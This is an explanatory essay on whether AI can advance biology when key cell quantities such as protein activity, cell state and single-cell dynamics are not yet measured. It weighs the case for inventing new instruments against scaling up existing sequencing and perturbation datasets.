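# Limits of AI in scientific discovery when key quantities cannot yet be measured

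## What it means for a quantity to be unmeasured

AI models in biology learn from recorded measurements. Laboratories have counted the RNA in hundreds of millions of single cells, and models now train on the results. For other properties that biologists care about, such as which proteins inside a living cell are active at a given second, no dataset of comparable size exists, and for some there are no data at all. Some researchers expect better models to work out the missing quantities from existing data, while others think somebody has to build new instruments or run new experiments first. Which view is right affects whether a research budget should go to computing, more measurements with existing instruments, the invention of new instruments, or trials in patients.

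A neutrophil, the most common kind of white blood cell, can chase a bacterium across a dish. *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* (Plesa, 2026) describes this chase as a control loop in which the cell senses where its prey is, moves, senses again and corrects its course until it catches the bacterium. The cell's next move depends on which stretches of its DNA are open for use, which genes it is copying into RNA, which proteins it has built from that RNA and where they are, and what shape the cell is in. A biologist who wants to predict or change that move would like to measure all of these.

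JCGM's *2.1 measurement*, an entry in the vocabulary that the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology maintains for standards laboratories, defines measurement as obtaining by experiment one or more values that one can reasonably attribute to a quantity. An annotation to the entry lets "by experiment" include models and calculations, so a quantity does not count as unmeasured just because its value comes partly from a model. Even a thermometer involves an inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* uses temperature as an example of indirect measurement, because the user infers it from the volume of mercury in a glass tube.

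An instrument is any device or laboratory method that turns a property of the world into a record, including microscopes, chemical assays and sequencing methods. An unmeasured quantity is a property for which no usable record exists, because nobody has recorded it, no instrument can record it, or nobody has defined it well enough to try. A proxy is a measured quantity that people use in place of the one that matters, as they often use RNA counts in place of protein activity. A hidden variable is an unmeasured quantity that affects the measured ones. If an enzyme at the neutrophil's front edge steers it, the enzyme's activity is a hidden variable in a film of the chase, because the film records every turn the cell makes but not what the enzyme is doing.

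### What single-cell RNA sequencing records

Most of the big datasets on individual cells come from single-cell RNA sequencing, which breaks cells open and counts the RNA copies of thousands of genes in each. In the common droplet version, a device traps each cell in a tiny drop with a bead. The bead carries short strands of DNA that include a barcode, a sequence that marks everything from that drop. Chemicals burst the cell, its RNA sticks to the strands, and enzymes copy each RNA molecule into DNA with the barcode attached. A sequencing machine reads the copies from all the cells together, and software sorts them by barcode and gene into a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene.

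The counts in that table are too low because droplet methods catch only 5 to 20 percent of a cell's RNA copies, according to Bunne and Regev (2026) in *Beyond Representation*. If a method has a one in ten chance of catching each copy, a gene with ten copies in the neutrophil will show a count of zero about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10), and a gene with two copies will show zero 81 percent of the time. So a zero is weak evidence that a gene is off. Software can correct much of this error by using patterns across many cells, and Bunne and Regev think the method would not have been transformative without it.

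Even a perfect count of RNA would leave out much of what the neutrophil is doing. RNA shows which proteins the cell can make, but not which are active, and sometimes not even which are present. *Representing and extracting knowledge from single-cell data* points out that a cell can contain a protein but none of the RNA that codes for it. Cells also modify proteins after making them, for instance by attaching a phosphate group, and Asimov Press' *How to Scale Proteomics* notes that neither DNA nor RNA reveals the resulting change in function. The position of each protein is also lost when the cell bursts, which is a serious problem because a neutrophil has to distinguish its front from its back.

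The table also has no column for metabolites, the small molecules a cell uses as fuel or building material, or for how fast they flow from one reaction to the next. Biohub's *Biology's blind spot* describes projects that aim to follow proteins and metabolites over time. One of them uses immune cells engineered to report their own activity from inside human tissue. The table omits the forces on a cell, its electrical signals and its past, too. *Dynamic control of cell state transitions during tissue morphogenesis* (Saraiva, Edwards-Jorquera and Barriga, 2026) explains that all of these affect what a cell does. For example, the packaging of a cell's DNA can store a memory of earlier signals and restrict how the cell responds to later ones.

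Changes in a single cell over time also go unmeasured, because sequencing destroys the cell and so records it only once. Laboratories can sequence fresh batches at successive times, but this shows how the population shifts, not how any single cell changes, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Integrating Dynamical Systems Modeling with Spatiotemporal scRNA-Seq Data Analysis*. If a gene is active in half the neutrophils at noon and in half of them at one o'clock, every cell may have changed or none may have, and the data would look the same in either case.

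Newer methods fill some of these gaps, so any list of what sequencing misses goes out of date fairly quickly. Bunne and Regev describe assays that measure RNA and proteins in the same cell, and others that record where each cell sat in the tissue.

### Why a number can be missing

Some quantities are unmeasured only because existing machines haven't been run enough times. A mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules from the masses of their fragments, can already measure many of the proteins in a single cell. According to Asimov Press, existing methods can handle about a dozen cells at once, but scientists would like to measure thousands in each experiment. More machines, or faster ones of the same kind, would provide the missing data.

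Other quantities can be measured, but only with a trade-off. Plesa argues that every tool in molecular biology sacrifices speed, breadth or the life of the cell. Fluorescent tags let a microscope follow a few proteins in a living neutrophil, while sequencing covers thousands of genes but kills the cell. Even a million measurements of each kind wouldn't show thousands of molecules changing in a single cell.

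A quantity can also be unmeasured because nobody has settled what it is. JCGM's entry adds that measurement presupposes a description of the quantity, and temperature lacked an adequate one for a long time, as the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature*. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometer makers worked to "Standards kept by each particular Workman" (quoted in NYU's lecture notes on the book). Fixed points such as the freezing and boiling of water offered a basis for a common scale, but establishing them took work. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports that the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 to put thermometry in order. Thermometers that agreed at both fixed points still disagreed in between. Where a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read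 26.

When thermometers disagreed, nobody could compare each with the true temperature to see which was right. A thermometer gives a reading Y, such as the height of a liquid, and its user needs a law, X = f(Y), to get the temperature X. Testing that law requires pairs of X and Y values, but X can only be measured with some thermometer, whose own law needs testing too. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means concerning laws).

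The French scientist Henri Victor Regnault made more progress with a weaker requirement, that thermometers of one type must at least agree with one another. In results from 1847, mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 of a degree of each other up to about 340 degrees. Such agreement doesn't prove that the readings are correct, and Regnault was also lucky. According to NYU's notes, two types of thermometer might each have passed the test and still disagreed with each other, in which case the test could not have picked between them.

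"Cell state" is in a similar position today. Saraiva and colleagues trace how its meaning changed with the available tools, from shape under the microscope, to stains and marker proteins, to the RNA profile. Plesa complains that in practice the definition "has shrunk to fit the instruments". Saraiva and colleagues give one widely accepted alternative, which defines a state by the functions a cell can perform, but this leaves open which functions to test and how. *Cell state transitions definitions and challenges* (2021) counts RNAs, proteins, shape, movement and attachment to other cells as parts of a cell's state, and adds that nobody can measure all of them together as they change.

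The parallel with temperature is loose, since temperature turned out to be a single number and cell state may be thousands of numbers, or several different things under one name. Even so, an AI model that predicts the neutrophil's RNA profile very well has predicted the cell's state only if the RNA profile is the state, and testing the model on RNA data cannot show whether it is.

Finally, some quantities can only be measured by waiting. It takes ten years to find out whether the person who gave the neutrophil will be alive in ten years. A trial of a drug meant to lengthen life has to run until enough people have died to show a difference, and a better sensor doesn't shorten the trial. Researchers use proxies, such as a blood marker that tends to change before patients get worse, but somebody has to wait for the outcome at least once to learn how good the proxy is. Plesa had a milder version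 of this problem while modelling how human cells age. Without measurements of the same donor across the years, Plesa had to average over donors of different ages.

### Perturbations and virtual cells

Observing cells, however closely, does not separate cause from effect. If two genes are active in the same neutrophils, one may activate the other, or something else may activate both. Biologists distinguish these possibilities with a perturbation, a deliberate change to a system to see what happens.

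CRISPRi, short for CRISPR interference, reduces the activity of a chosen gene. The experimenter gives cells a disabled form of Cas9, a bacterial protein that normally cuts DNA, and a short guide RNA that matches a site near the start of the gene. The guide leads the disabled Cas9 to that site, where it binds without cutting and obstructs the machinery that copies the gene into RNA. Many versions carry an extra part that makes the surrounding DNA harder for this machinery to access. The level of the gene's RNA falls, and the level of the protein it encodes falls more slowly as existing copies break down. Because the DNA sequence doesn't change, biologists call this a knockdown and use "knockout" for edits that disable the gene itself.

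Perturb-seq combines changes of this kind with single-cell RNA sequencing and can test up to thousands of genes in one experiment. Experimenters mix guides for many genes and add them to a large population of cells, usually at a low enough dose that most cells that receive a guide get only one. They then sequence each cell's RNA and identify its guide at the same time. Comparing cells that carry a guide against gene A with cells that carry a harmless guide gives the average effect of turning A down. The effect can only be measured as an average over groups because nobody can sequence the same cell with and without the change. Neutrophils are poorly suited to this method because they are short-lived and cannot divide. Much of the work uses cell lines that grow well in a dish, and how far the results apply to cells in the body has to be established separately.

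Bunne and Regev note that there are far more combinations of perturbations than anyone can test. Twenty thousand genes make about 200 million pairs. At a hundred cells per pair, testing every pair in one cell type would take 20 billion cells, while the largest models now train on hundreds of millions.

This is the appeal of a virtual cell, a model meant to predict how a cell responds to a perturbation nobody has tried on it. Earlier cell models relied mostly on hand-written rules, with some parameters fitted to data. The first to cover a whole organism, a bacterium, dates from 2012. *How to Build the Virtual Cell with Artificial Intelligence* (Bunne, Roohani et al., 2024) proposed instead that neural networks should learn the cell's behaviour directly from data, at scales from molecules to tissues. A biologist could then predict how a neutrophil would respond if gene A's expression were reduced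 and drug B were added, without running the experiment. The model would also attach a confidence to each prediction, so that laboratories could collect data where confidence is lowest. Two years later, Bunne and Regev still described existing models as first steps toward a virtual cell, with "partial success" on perturbations absent from the training data.

### Three bottlenecks behind one complaint

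When a model is wrong about neutrophils, people tend to blame "the data". They may mean that the right instrument doesn't exist, that existing instruments haven't produced enough data, or that the data is fine but the analysis is poor.

If unlimited time on the machines it already owns would give a laboratory the missing number, the bottleneck is too little data. For example, Bunne and Regev mention cell types that make up 0.1 percent of a tissue. A sample of a thousand cells contains about one of them, so finding a hundred means sequencing about a hundred thousand cells. If much better analysts could get the number without extra machine time, the bottleneck is poor analysis. This was the case whenever a learning algorithm found an unnoticed group of cells in RNA counts that somebody had already collected. If neither more machine time nor better analysts would help, the laboratory lacks an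 instrument.

People disagree most about that last diagnosis, because it is hard to know in advance what a much better analyst could do. Dataconomy, a technology news site, argues that a model of any size trained on cells removed from their tissue cannot learn how signals travel through the tissue, because preparing the sample destroyed those signals. This is true of signals that left no trace in the cells' RNA, but some signals do leave traces, and mathematical methods exist for deciding when a trace is enough to infer the signal. People can also be hopeful about AI without thinking that analysis is the only problem. Bunne and Regev expect a great deal from virtual cells and still write that biology needs new technologies "to make the invisible measurable".

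Two of the reasons a quantity can be unmeasured fit none of the three bottlenecks. Some quantities, such as cell state, still lack a definition, which more machine time won't provide. Others can be measured only after a wait, sometimes ten years, that a better instrument won't shorten.

The four main views in the dispute differ over which obstacle matters most. Plesa thinks the key experiments are impossible at any budget until somebody invents instruments that can read and alter a cell's state without destroying it. Others think today's instruments are good enough and that biologists should use them on far more cells, conditions and perturbations. Researchers with the most faith in AI think greater intelligence can infer much of what is missing from existing measurements and pick out the few experiments still worth doing. Others think the main limits are poor disease models, slow human trials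 and weak theory. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *It's Time to Teach AI Some Biology* raises this concern about testing ideas in animals whose biology doesn't always match ours.

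## The case that new instruments must come first

The argument for putting instruments first has four steps:

1. A model can learn only what its data carry.
2. Today's data lack most of the variables that drive a cell's behaviour.
3. No budget can buy the missing data, because no instrument records those variables in a living cell.
4. So the speed at which people invent instruments sets the pace of progress.

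The claim that a model can't learn what its data don't contain is close to a truism, though people still look for ways around it. Whether today's data lack the important variables, and whether money could buy measurements of them, are factual questions. The conclusion that new instruments must come first also assumes that nothing else, such as the length of clinical trials, is slower than inventing them.

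### Why a model cannot learn what nobody recorded

In August 2026 Transformer, a publication about AI, ran an article on why even superintelligence might not cure cancer as quickly as AI companies expect. Its central claim, "That which has not been measured cannot become training data", is true by definition. But the case that new instruments must come first depends on a stronger claim, that no model, however clever, could make up for the missing measurements.

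Suppose two neutrophils look the same in every record anyone has. An enzyme that nobody has measured is active on the left side of one and the right side of the other, so one is about to turn left and the other right. A model given identical records has no basis for predicting different turns. If half of such cells go each way, no model of any size will be right more than half the time on average. A million more records of the same kind would give a very precise estimate of the fifty-fifty split, but wouldn't help predict which way the next cell will turn.

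McCarty's 2024 essay *Levers for Biological Progress* describes mice from which scientists had deleted a gene called Akt1. About 40 percent of them died as newborns, while the rest survived and seemed entirely normal. A model given only the fact of the deletion could do no better than predict survival for every mouse, and it would be wrong for about 40 percent of them. Something else separated the two groups, but it may have been something an existing machine could read, such as a difference elsewhere in their DNA. The example therefore shows that an unrecorded variable can matter a lot, but not that finding it requires a new instrument.

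Sometimes nobody suspects that the variable exists. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why a project kept failing. The cause was a chemical that leached out of a rubber gasket in a culture well and interfered with an enzyme. No dataset of the laboratory's results would have included the gasket as a variable.

One proposed way around the problem is to simulate the body from first principles. Transformer objects that meteorologists can do something like this because they have equations for the atmosphere, whereas biologists have no comparable rules and can't even list everything a body contains. Another proposal is to mine the decades of biomedical data already in archives, but much of it is in bad shape. The article's writer, who trained as a neuroscientist less than ten years ago, learned to record surgical measurements in a wide-ruled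 notebook. AI could probably help a great deal with transcribing and sorting such records, but it can't restore a variable that nobody wrote down.

### Fast, alive and broad

Plesa, who has spent ten years building predictive models of how human cells age, argues that the unmeasured variables are mostly the ones that matter for controlling a cell. A neutrophil senses, moves and corrects itself within seconds. Its RNA changes over hours, and sequencing results take several days. A microscope is fast enough and leaves the cell alive, but it can follow only three or four fluorescent proteins before their colours start to blend.

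Plesa sums this up by saying that a biologist can have any two of fast, alive and broad. That may overstate what sequencing offers, since Plesa's own description makes it only broad. As McCarty points out, a few newer methods can read many RNAs from a cell without killing it, but RNA is still the layer that changes over hours.

Researchers who sequence fresh batches of cells at successive times often average the results, and Plesa objects that an average of many paths can be a path that no cell took. If half the neutrophils in a dish go left around an obstacle and half go right, their average position passes straight through it. Similarly, if a gene in each of a thousand cells switches from off to fully on in an instant, at a random moment within a ten-hour period, its average activity rises smoothly over those ten hours. A model that learned the average would predict a half-active gene at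 hour five, when the gene in every cell is either off or fully on.

Single-cell sequencing would at least show that the gene is on in half the cells and off in the other half at hour five. But it measures each cell only once, so it can't distinguish cells where the gene switches on permanently from cells where it flickers on and off. A drug that works by holding the gene on might help only the flickering cells.

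Plesa concedes that a population is sometimes the right thing to study, but wants to control the particular cell. This seems too strict for a lot of medicine, since a drug reaches enormous numbers of cells at once and a doctor may only need most of them to respond. But averages mislead when a few cells decide the outcome, as often happens in cancer. Transformer gives the example of a tumour that has stopped responding to a drug. A biopsy shows the doctor only some of its cells at one moment, while the tumour is growing fast and contains many different mutations. Researchers can watch a tumour culture evolve in a dish, but the dish doesn't reproduce most of the body.

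### Steering a cell

Plesa argues that attempts to steer complex systems often fail because people use open-loop control, planning a series of actions and carrying it out without checking. Closed-loop control measures the system as it changes and corrects errors. In tests of the German V-2 rocket in 1943, half the prototypes landed within three miles of the target. Today a Falcon 9 booster lands on a barge of roughly 300 by 170 feet. The physics hasn't changed, but the Falcon 9 uses sensor readings to make thousands of small adjustments on the way down. Plesa's argument is a reply to the objection, which some biologists would make, that cells are too complicated to control however well anyone measures them.

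Feedback keeps errors small only if measurements arrive quickly. Suppose random, independent disturbances push a rocket sideways by about one unit at each step. Their combined effect typically grows as the square root of the number of steps, so after 100 steps without correction the rocket will be about ten units off course. If a controller measures the position at every step and cancels the error, only the latest push remains, and the rocket stays within about one unit. If the measurements arrive 99 steps late, the controller can't correct for the most recent 99 pushes, and the typical error returns to about ten units. Sequencing kills the cell, but even if it didn't, a result that takes several days couldn't be used to steer a cell that changes course in seconds.

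Plesa's rocket comparison is oversimplified. The V-2 wasn't purely open-loop, because gyroscopes steered it while its engine burned. More seriously, a rocket's guidance system tracks fairly few quantities, such as position, speed and orientation, and a thermostat tracks one. The comparison therefore supports the case for fast measurement in living cells much better than the case for measuring thousands of things at once. Plesa's best biological example, the voltage clamp, also controls only one variable, using continuous feedback to hold a nerve cell's voltage at a chosen level.

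Plesa calls that a proof of concept and notes that voltage is only one of the thousands of variables that define a cell's state. But nobody knows how many of them must be measured to steer a neutrophil. Existing microscopes may be enough if the number is four, but if it is four hundred, Plesa is right that no existing instrument comes close. The instrument Plesa wants would also have to act on the cell as quickly as it reads it, so even a perfect sensor would not be enough on its own.

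### Would money buy the missing data?

Plesa's boldest claim is that the key experiments are impossible at any budget. Others who argue that new instruments must come first make weaker claims, and some of their evidence points to a different bottleneck.

In Owl Posting's *Wet-lab innovations will lead the AI revolution in biology*, Abhishaike Mahajan argues that modellers are running out of good data. ("Wet-lab" work is done on physical samples.) To be worth training on, a new kind of data should be complex, closely connected to how the body works, and practical to collect in bulk. Protein sequences, protein structures, genomes and RNA profiles meet all three conditions, but Mahajan thinks modellers have already used most of what is public. Measurements inside living animals and records of which proteins bind to each other meet the first two, but are hard to collect in bulk.

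Mahajan expects new laboratory methods to fix this, and the favourite candidate is DNA tagging. An experimenter attaches a different stretch of DNA to each of many molecules, mixes them, runs a single test on the whole mixture and sequences the tags of the molecules that passed. Sequencing is so cheap that one experiment can produce tens of thousands or even millions of measurements. DNA tagging counts as a new instrument here, although it runs on an old machine. It probably wouldn't satisfy Plesa, because counting tags at the end of a test doesn't follow a cell through time.

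There are reasons to discount the essay a little. Mahajan says it expresses "mildly more conviction" than its author holds, and discloses working for Dyno Therapeutics, a company built on a method of this type. Newer results also weaken one of its supporting claims. Mahajan wrote that the largest models of single-cell RNA had achieved little despite all their data, but Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, report a model that recovers 49 percent of the achievable signal, against 33 percent for predicting the average response. But CellGemma predicts RNA, so its success doesn't show whether RNA is the right thing to predict.

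McCarty writes that many of biology's bottlenecks are "biophysical, rather than computational", and asks for two things. The first is faster and cheaper experiments. Copying a piece of DNA and getting it into cells can take a week, for example, and a laboratory could do more of this with more money and better versions of the tools it has. The second is tools that measure how a cell changes over time, and only this request is for new instruments. McCarty's best evidence that existing instruments have missed something is glycoRNAs, which are RNAs with sugars attached. Nobody had seen them until a few years ago because the standard methods for studying RNA filtered them out.

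But McCarty also gives an example that casts doubt on whether better instruments are enough. Measurement improved enormously as the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, but McCarty concludes that the ability to read DNA has outpaced the ability to understand it. McCarty's explanation is that a genome is like a list of ingredients, and that biologists still need to measure how the cell uses them. That seems plausible, but a theorist could conclude from the same history that biology needed better ideas.

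Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that science will end up limited by people's ability to gather the most useful observations as well as by cleverness. Kimmel's examples mostly involve obstacles other than missing instruments. A company can't scale up measurements of how long a primate lives, because it has to wait for the primate to live that long. Robots still struggle with laboratory work that depends on faint signals and constant small decisions, and Kimmel thinks nothing yet reproduces the human hand, but better robots would mainly produce more of the data that people can already collect. Both examples support the view that the difficulty of gathering observations limits progress, which is easier to defend than the view that missing instruments do.

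### What Brenner said

Advocates of new tools like to quote the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner, who supposedly said that science advances through new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, "probably in that order". In *Life sentences*, Brenner (2002) traces the line to handwritten notes for a talk in Basel on 20 March 1980. In the notes, Brenner wrote that much progress depends on "the interplay of techniques, discoveries and new ideas", and ranked them "in that order of decreasing importance". A report of the meeting in *Nature* on 5 June 1980 left out both "interplay" and "decreasing importance".

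Brenner ranked the three by importance and said that they work on one another, so an idea can also tell people which technique to build. The familiar version is easily read instead as a sequence in which the technique arrives first and the ideas follow. In the same talk, Brenner also complained about technique, saying that many young biologists felt resources and logistics counted for more than ability in parts of their field, and wanted them to have the option of working on hard, unpopular problems. Brenner did rank techniques first, so the quotation is fair support for the instrument view, but it is one biologist's impression of the 1970s, qualified with "probably".

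### Where the other views disagree

Most people who want instruments first are optimistic about AI. Transformer's article says AI could improve every researcher's workflow, including the choice of experiments, and McCarty thinks it will speed up the invention of tools but isn't strictly necessary. Plesa's argument depends on AI working well. Plesa says biologists once needed a theory to make sense of their data, but a neural network can now find the pattern without one, so measurement is the remaining constraint. Kalashnikov (2026), in *Beyond scaling thesis in biology*, accepts that better models and better-chosen experiments help, but argues that instruments limit what either can achieve.

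People who want to run today's instruments on far more cells reject the claim that money can't buy the missing data. If enough before-and-after measurements, under enough different perturbations, can predict what a drug will do, they don't need a continuous recording of every molecule in a neutrophil.

People with more faith in intelligence can agree that identical records lead to identical predictions, but they doubt that records are identical very often, since a hidden enzyme may affect some of the thousands of things a laboratory does measure. Mahajan takes this possibility seriously and lists several ways that computation alone might succeed, such as combining existing kinds of data or cleaning up bad datasets. Mahajan is most persuaded by the idea that existing models may already contain far more information than their outputs show, and need only some further training to bring it out.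 This is more plausible for slow processes than for the chase, which can be over before the cell's RNA has changed much.

Somebody who thinks human trials are the main limit can accept everything Plesa says about neutrophils and still reject the conclusion, because a perfect instrument for cells in a dish wouldn't shorten a ten-year trial. Those who want more theory object to the idea that neural networks have made theory optional. Aghayeva (2026), in *On the Role of Theory in Biology*, argues that theory has helped produce discoveries in biology and hasn't just generalised from data afterwards. Theory can also help with the problems that large molecular datasets have created, according to Fine, Creeggan and colleagues (2026) in *Philosophy of Biology*. Plesa's own favourite case gives them some support. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used the voltage clamp to work out how nerve cells fire,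 and by Plesa's account they needed a theory of ion channels before they could write an equation.

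## The case for running existing instruments at much larger scale

Researchers who want to scale up today's instruments blame the weakness of cell models on too few perturbations, too few cell types, and incompatible records. Although a neutrophil can change direction within seconds, a patient usually takes a drug for days or weeks, so a model may be able to predict the drug's effects just from how treated cells differ from untreated ones a day later. Sequencing can already measure that difference.

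### Why more data might be enough

The main reason for optimism is that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program, learned to predict protein shapes from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of molecular structures measured in the laboratory. In *If AI Can Model Cells, Science Can Deliver Cures*, Chan (2026), who co-founded the nonprofit research institute Biohub with Mark Zuckerberg, argues that the same technology should be able to model whole cells if somebody builds a comparable archive for them. According to GEN's *Virtual cells go multiscale to predict complex biology*, the PDB took five decades to reach more than 253,000 structures, and cells have no equivalent yet.

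Perturbations are the second reason. Suppose a model wrongly infers that gene A activates gene B because the two are active in the same cells. Observing a billion more cells would only strengthen the mistake, but a few hundred cells with A turned down could expose it. Carr, in *4 strategies for scaling biological data for AI-based discovery*, expects that perturbing each gene in each cell type would give "a fundamental causative understanding of how cells function". That's probably too strong, because if turning down A lowers B, the experiment shows that A affects B but not the steps in between.

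Laboratories have tried very few of the possible experiments. The Arc Institute, a California nonprofit, trained its virtual cell model STATE on 167 million observed cells and more than 100 million perturbed ones. That data covers 70 human cell contexts, according to *Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative*. Seventy is a small sample, because a drug can affect a liver cell and a neutrophil quite differently, and either may respond differently during an infection.

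Old data are also hard to combine. Suppose one laboratory sequences neutrophils from healthy people and another sequences them from patients. If the second laboratory's chemicals catch fewer RNA copies, a model can't separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the laboratory, and another million cells from each laboratory won't help. *A path towards AI-scale, interoperable biological data* (Aevermann, Califano and colleagues, 2025) describes the paradox that huge volumes of data keep getting easier to produce but can't be merged because they lack common standards.

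One proposal for making results from different laboratories comparable is to use shared formats and have most experiments include the same tissue type. If two laboratories get different results for that tissue, the difference gives an estimate of how far their methods disagree. The Arc Institute's scBaseCount instead uses AI agents to collect public single-cell datasets and process them all in the same way. This removes differences caused by the laboratories' software, but not those caused by how they handled the cells.

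### How many cells a model would need

Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, says that today's datasets contain hundreds of millions of cells and that an accurate model will need billions and eventually trillions (Reuters, published by KSL as *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*, October 2026). The figure for today's datasets is approximate, since in April Rives had put most of them at about a billion cells (Axios, *Zuckerberg-backed Biohub bets $500M on AI biology*, 2026).

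A rough calculation gives numbers of similar size. Knocking down each of 20,000 genes separately, with a hundred cells per knockdown, takes 2 million cells for one cell type in one condition. A billion cells would cover 500 combinations of cell type and condition, such as 50 cell types in ten conditions. Testing every pair of genes takes 20 billion cells per cell type, so a trillion cells would cover 50 cell types in a single condition. Testing every set of three genes would take about 130 trillion cells for one cell type.

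No programme will ever test everything, then, and the number of cells needed depends on how well a model can predict the untested combinations from the tested ones. In language models, error has tended to follow a scaling law of roughly this form:

E = E₀ + A × N^(−a)

N is the amount of data, A is a constant, and a determines how quickly error falls as data increase. Going from a hundred million cells to a trillion multiplies N by 10,000. This removes about 60 percent of the error above E₀ if a is 0.1, and about 94 percent if a is 0.3. Axios quotes Rives as saying that nobody yet knows the slope of the law for cells, so "trillions" is an informed guess. The same article paraphrases him as saying that the usefulness of a model's predictions grows exponentially with data. That would be far better than in language models, where each equal cut in error requires multiplying the amount of data.

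The disagreement with Plesa is largely about E₀, the error that remains no matter how much data of the same kind a model gets. E₀ includes any error caused by unmeasured variables inside the cell.

### The programmes

Aevermann and colleagues wrote their roadmap for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation behind Biohub. It calls for data from 100 million cells from 25 animal species, to show how cell types evolved. Another 100 million cells would come from 10,000 people and 100 mice whose genomes the project would also sequence, so that researchers could use inherited differences as natural perturbations. A further 250 million cells would have genes altered by CRISPR, and 70 million would be treated with drugs. The total is 520 million new cells, well short of the billions Rives now has in mind.

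In April 2026 Biohub launched the Virtual Biology Initiative with $500 million over five years. In October new partners raised the total to $1.8 billion, which Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) divides as follows:

| Contributor | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | $400 million for new measurement technology, $100 million for research outside Biohub |
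| US Department of Energy | More than $500 million over five years | Laboratory measurement, modelling and computing |
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | More than $500 million, already spent | Existing datasets and archives |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million together | New technologies and datasets |

More than a quarter of the headline figure is therefore the past cost of data that NIH already holds. Standardising those data could still be valuable, because it would address the problem of scattered records fairly cheaply. The results are meant to be public, but companies that help pay get a year of exclusive access first (Constantin, 2026, *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push*). Rives told Reuters to expect a first dataset in about a year and accurate predictive models within five years, but the five-year forecast is hard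 to reconcile with the fact that the scaling law is unknown.

The best-known large drug dataset is Tahoe-100M, from Tahoe Therapeutics. It records RNA from 100 million cells, taken from 50 cancer cell lines after about 1,100 drug treatments, or roughly 1,800 cells for each combination of line and treatment. Tahoe, Arc and Biohub are partners in another dataset, with more than 120 million cells and 225,000 perturbation interactions, or about 530 cells per interaction. The newer dataset spreads its cells over far more experiments, which makes sense if models need more varied data. But even 100 million cells from cancer lines may be little help in understanding other kinds of cell, such as neutrophils.

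The Billion Cells Project, which began in 2025, coordinates 17 sequencing projects at universities and institutes, according to Biohub (2026). Its industry partners, 10x Genomics and Ultima Genomics, sell equipment for such work, as does Illumina, which is planning its own Billion Cell Atlas. All three companies gain from larger experiments whether or not the models turn out to be accurate.

AI developers have started to pay for data as well. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation committed more than $125 million to public biomedical datasets for AI research, according to *AI企业向生物学研究链条上游延伸* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The article says AI companies more widely are moving from using data others have collected to helping design the experiments, and cautions that larger datasets don't necessarily produce better predictions.

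### Data made for machines

In *Black-box data*, Naef and Bronstein (2026) think biologists should be looking for "the next PDB" rather than "the next AlphaFold", which they often talk about finding. The PDB took thousands of structural biologists half a century to build, and Naef and Bronstein cite an estimate that it cost up to $50 billion. Funding for the whole Virtual Biology Initiative comes to less than 4 percent of that sum. Unless each measurement becomes far cheaper, nobody will be able to afford a similar archive for every branch of biology.

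Naef and Bronstein propose to save money by no longer requiring that people be able to read the data. Biologists tend to prefer a few clean measurements about a question that interests them, and the archives reflect those interests. In a collection of 11,016 high-quality structures of proteins bound to small molecules, ten of the more than 500 protein families accounted for more than 45 percent of the structures. Failed experiments rarely get published, so training data also contains few examples of what doesn't work.

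Neural networks can tolerate much more noise. Naef and Bronstein cite an experiment in which networks learned to recognise handwritten digits with over 90 percent accuracy, although the training data had a hundred wrong labels for every right one. A hundred labels assigned at random give each of the ten digits about ten, and the one correct label brings the right digit to about eleven. Given enough images, a network can detect that small excess. But this depends on the errors being random. If a laboratory's errors are all biased in the same direction, as in the example of the healthy and sick neutrophils, more data will only make a model more confident of the wrong answer.

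The term "black-box data" refers to records that require a lot of computation and strong prior assumptions to yield the quantity of interest. An early example comes from shotgun sequencing, which breaks a genome into millions of pieces. Each piece is too short to be informative by itself, but software can reassemble the genome by matching overlaps between pieces.

A newer example uses DNA tagging, the approach Mahajan favours, to measure how stable proteins are. Experimenters expose a mixture of tagged proteins to increasing doses of enzymes that cut proteins, then count the tags on the proteins that remain intact. A tightly folded protein is harder to cut, so the dose at which its count drops gives an estimate of its stability. The method has produced more than 776,000 measurements.

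Raw data can help a model even when they don't measure the quantity it will predict. The Protein Data Bank has only about 6,500 RNA structures, but certain chemicals react more readily with the flexible or unpaired parts of an RNA strand and leave marks that a sequencing machine can detect. Although the marks don't give the strand's shape, models that first trained on marks from 40 million sequences got much better at predicting shapes when they went on to train on the known structures.

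One of Naef and Bronstein's examples needed no new measurements. Nuclear magnetic resonance, a method for studying molecules in a magnetic field, produces a peak for each of many parts of a protein, and some peaks are often missing. Researchers used to attribute the missing peaks to experimental problems, but when part of a protein moves back and forth at certain speeds, the movement can blur its peak until it disappears. A model called Dyna-1 was trained on the missing peaks in the records of about 10,000 proteins to predict which parts move. This example supports better analysis at least as much as it supports collecting more data.

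Naef and Bronstein have a financial interest in this approach because they hold equity in Proxima Bio, which produces data of this kind and is one of their examples. They acknowledge that models trained on messy data still need clean data for testing, and that somebody who knows the biology has to judge whether the messy data contain enough signal. They also point out that single-cell biology lacks the clear question and regular contest to measure progress that came with the PDB. If nobody has settled what a cell's state is, it isn't obvious what an archive of cell states should contain.

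### Where this becomes a demand for new instruments

Many of these methods already count as new instruments, and the large programmes call for more. NIH (2026) says that training predictive models will require measurements from many more cell types and conditions, and technologies that study cells "at scales and speeds that current instruments cannot capture". In line with Plesa's view, Carr writes that researchers can't rely on static snapshots to learn how disease occurs, and Chan writes that nobody has ever observed the vast majority of cellular activity.

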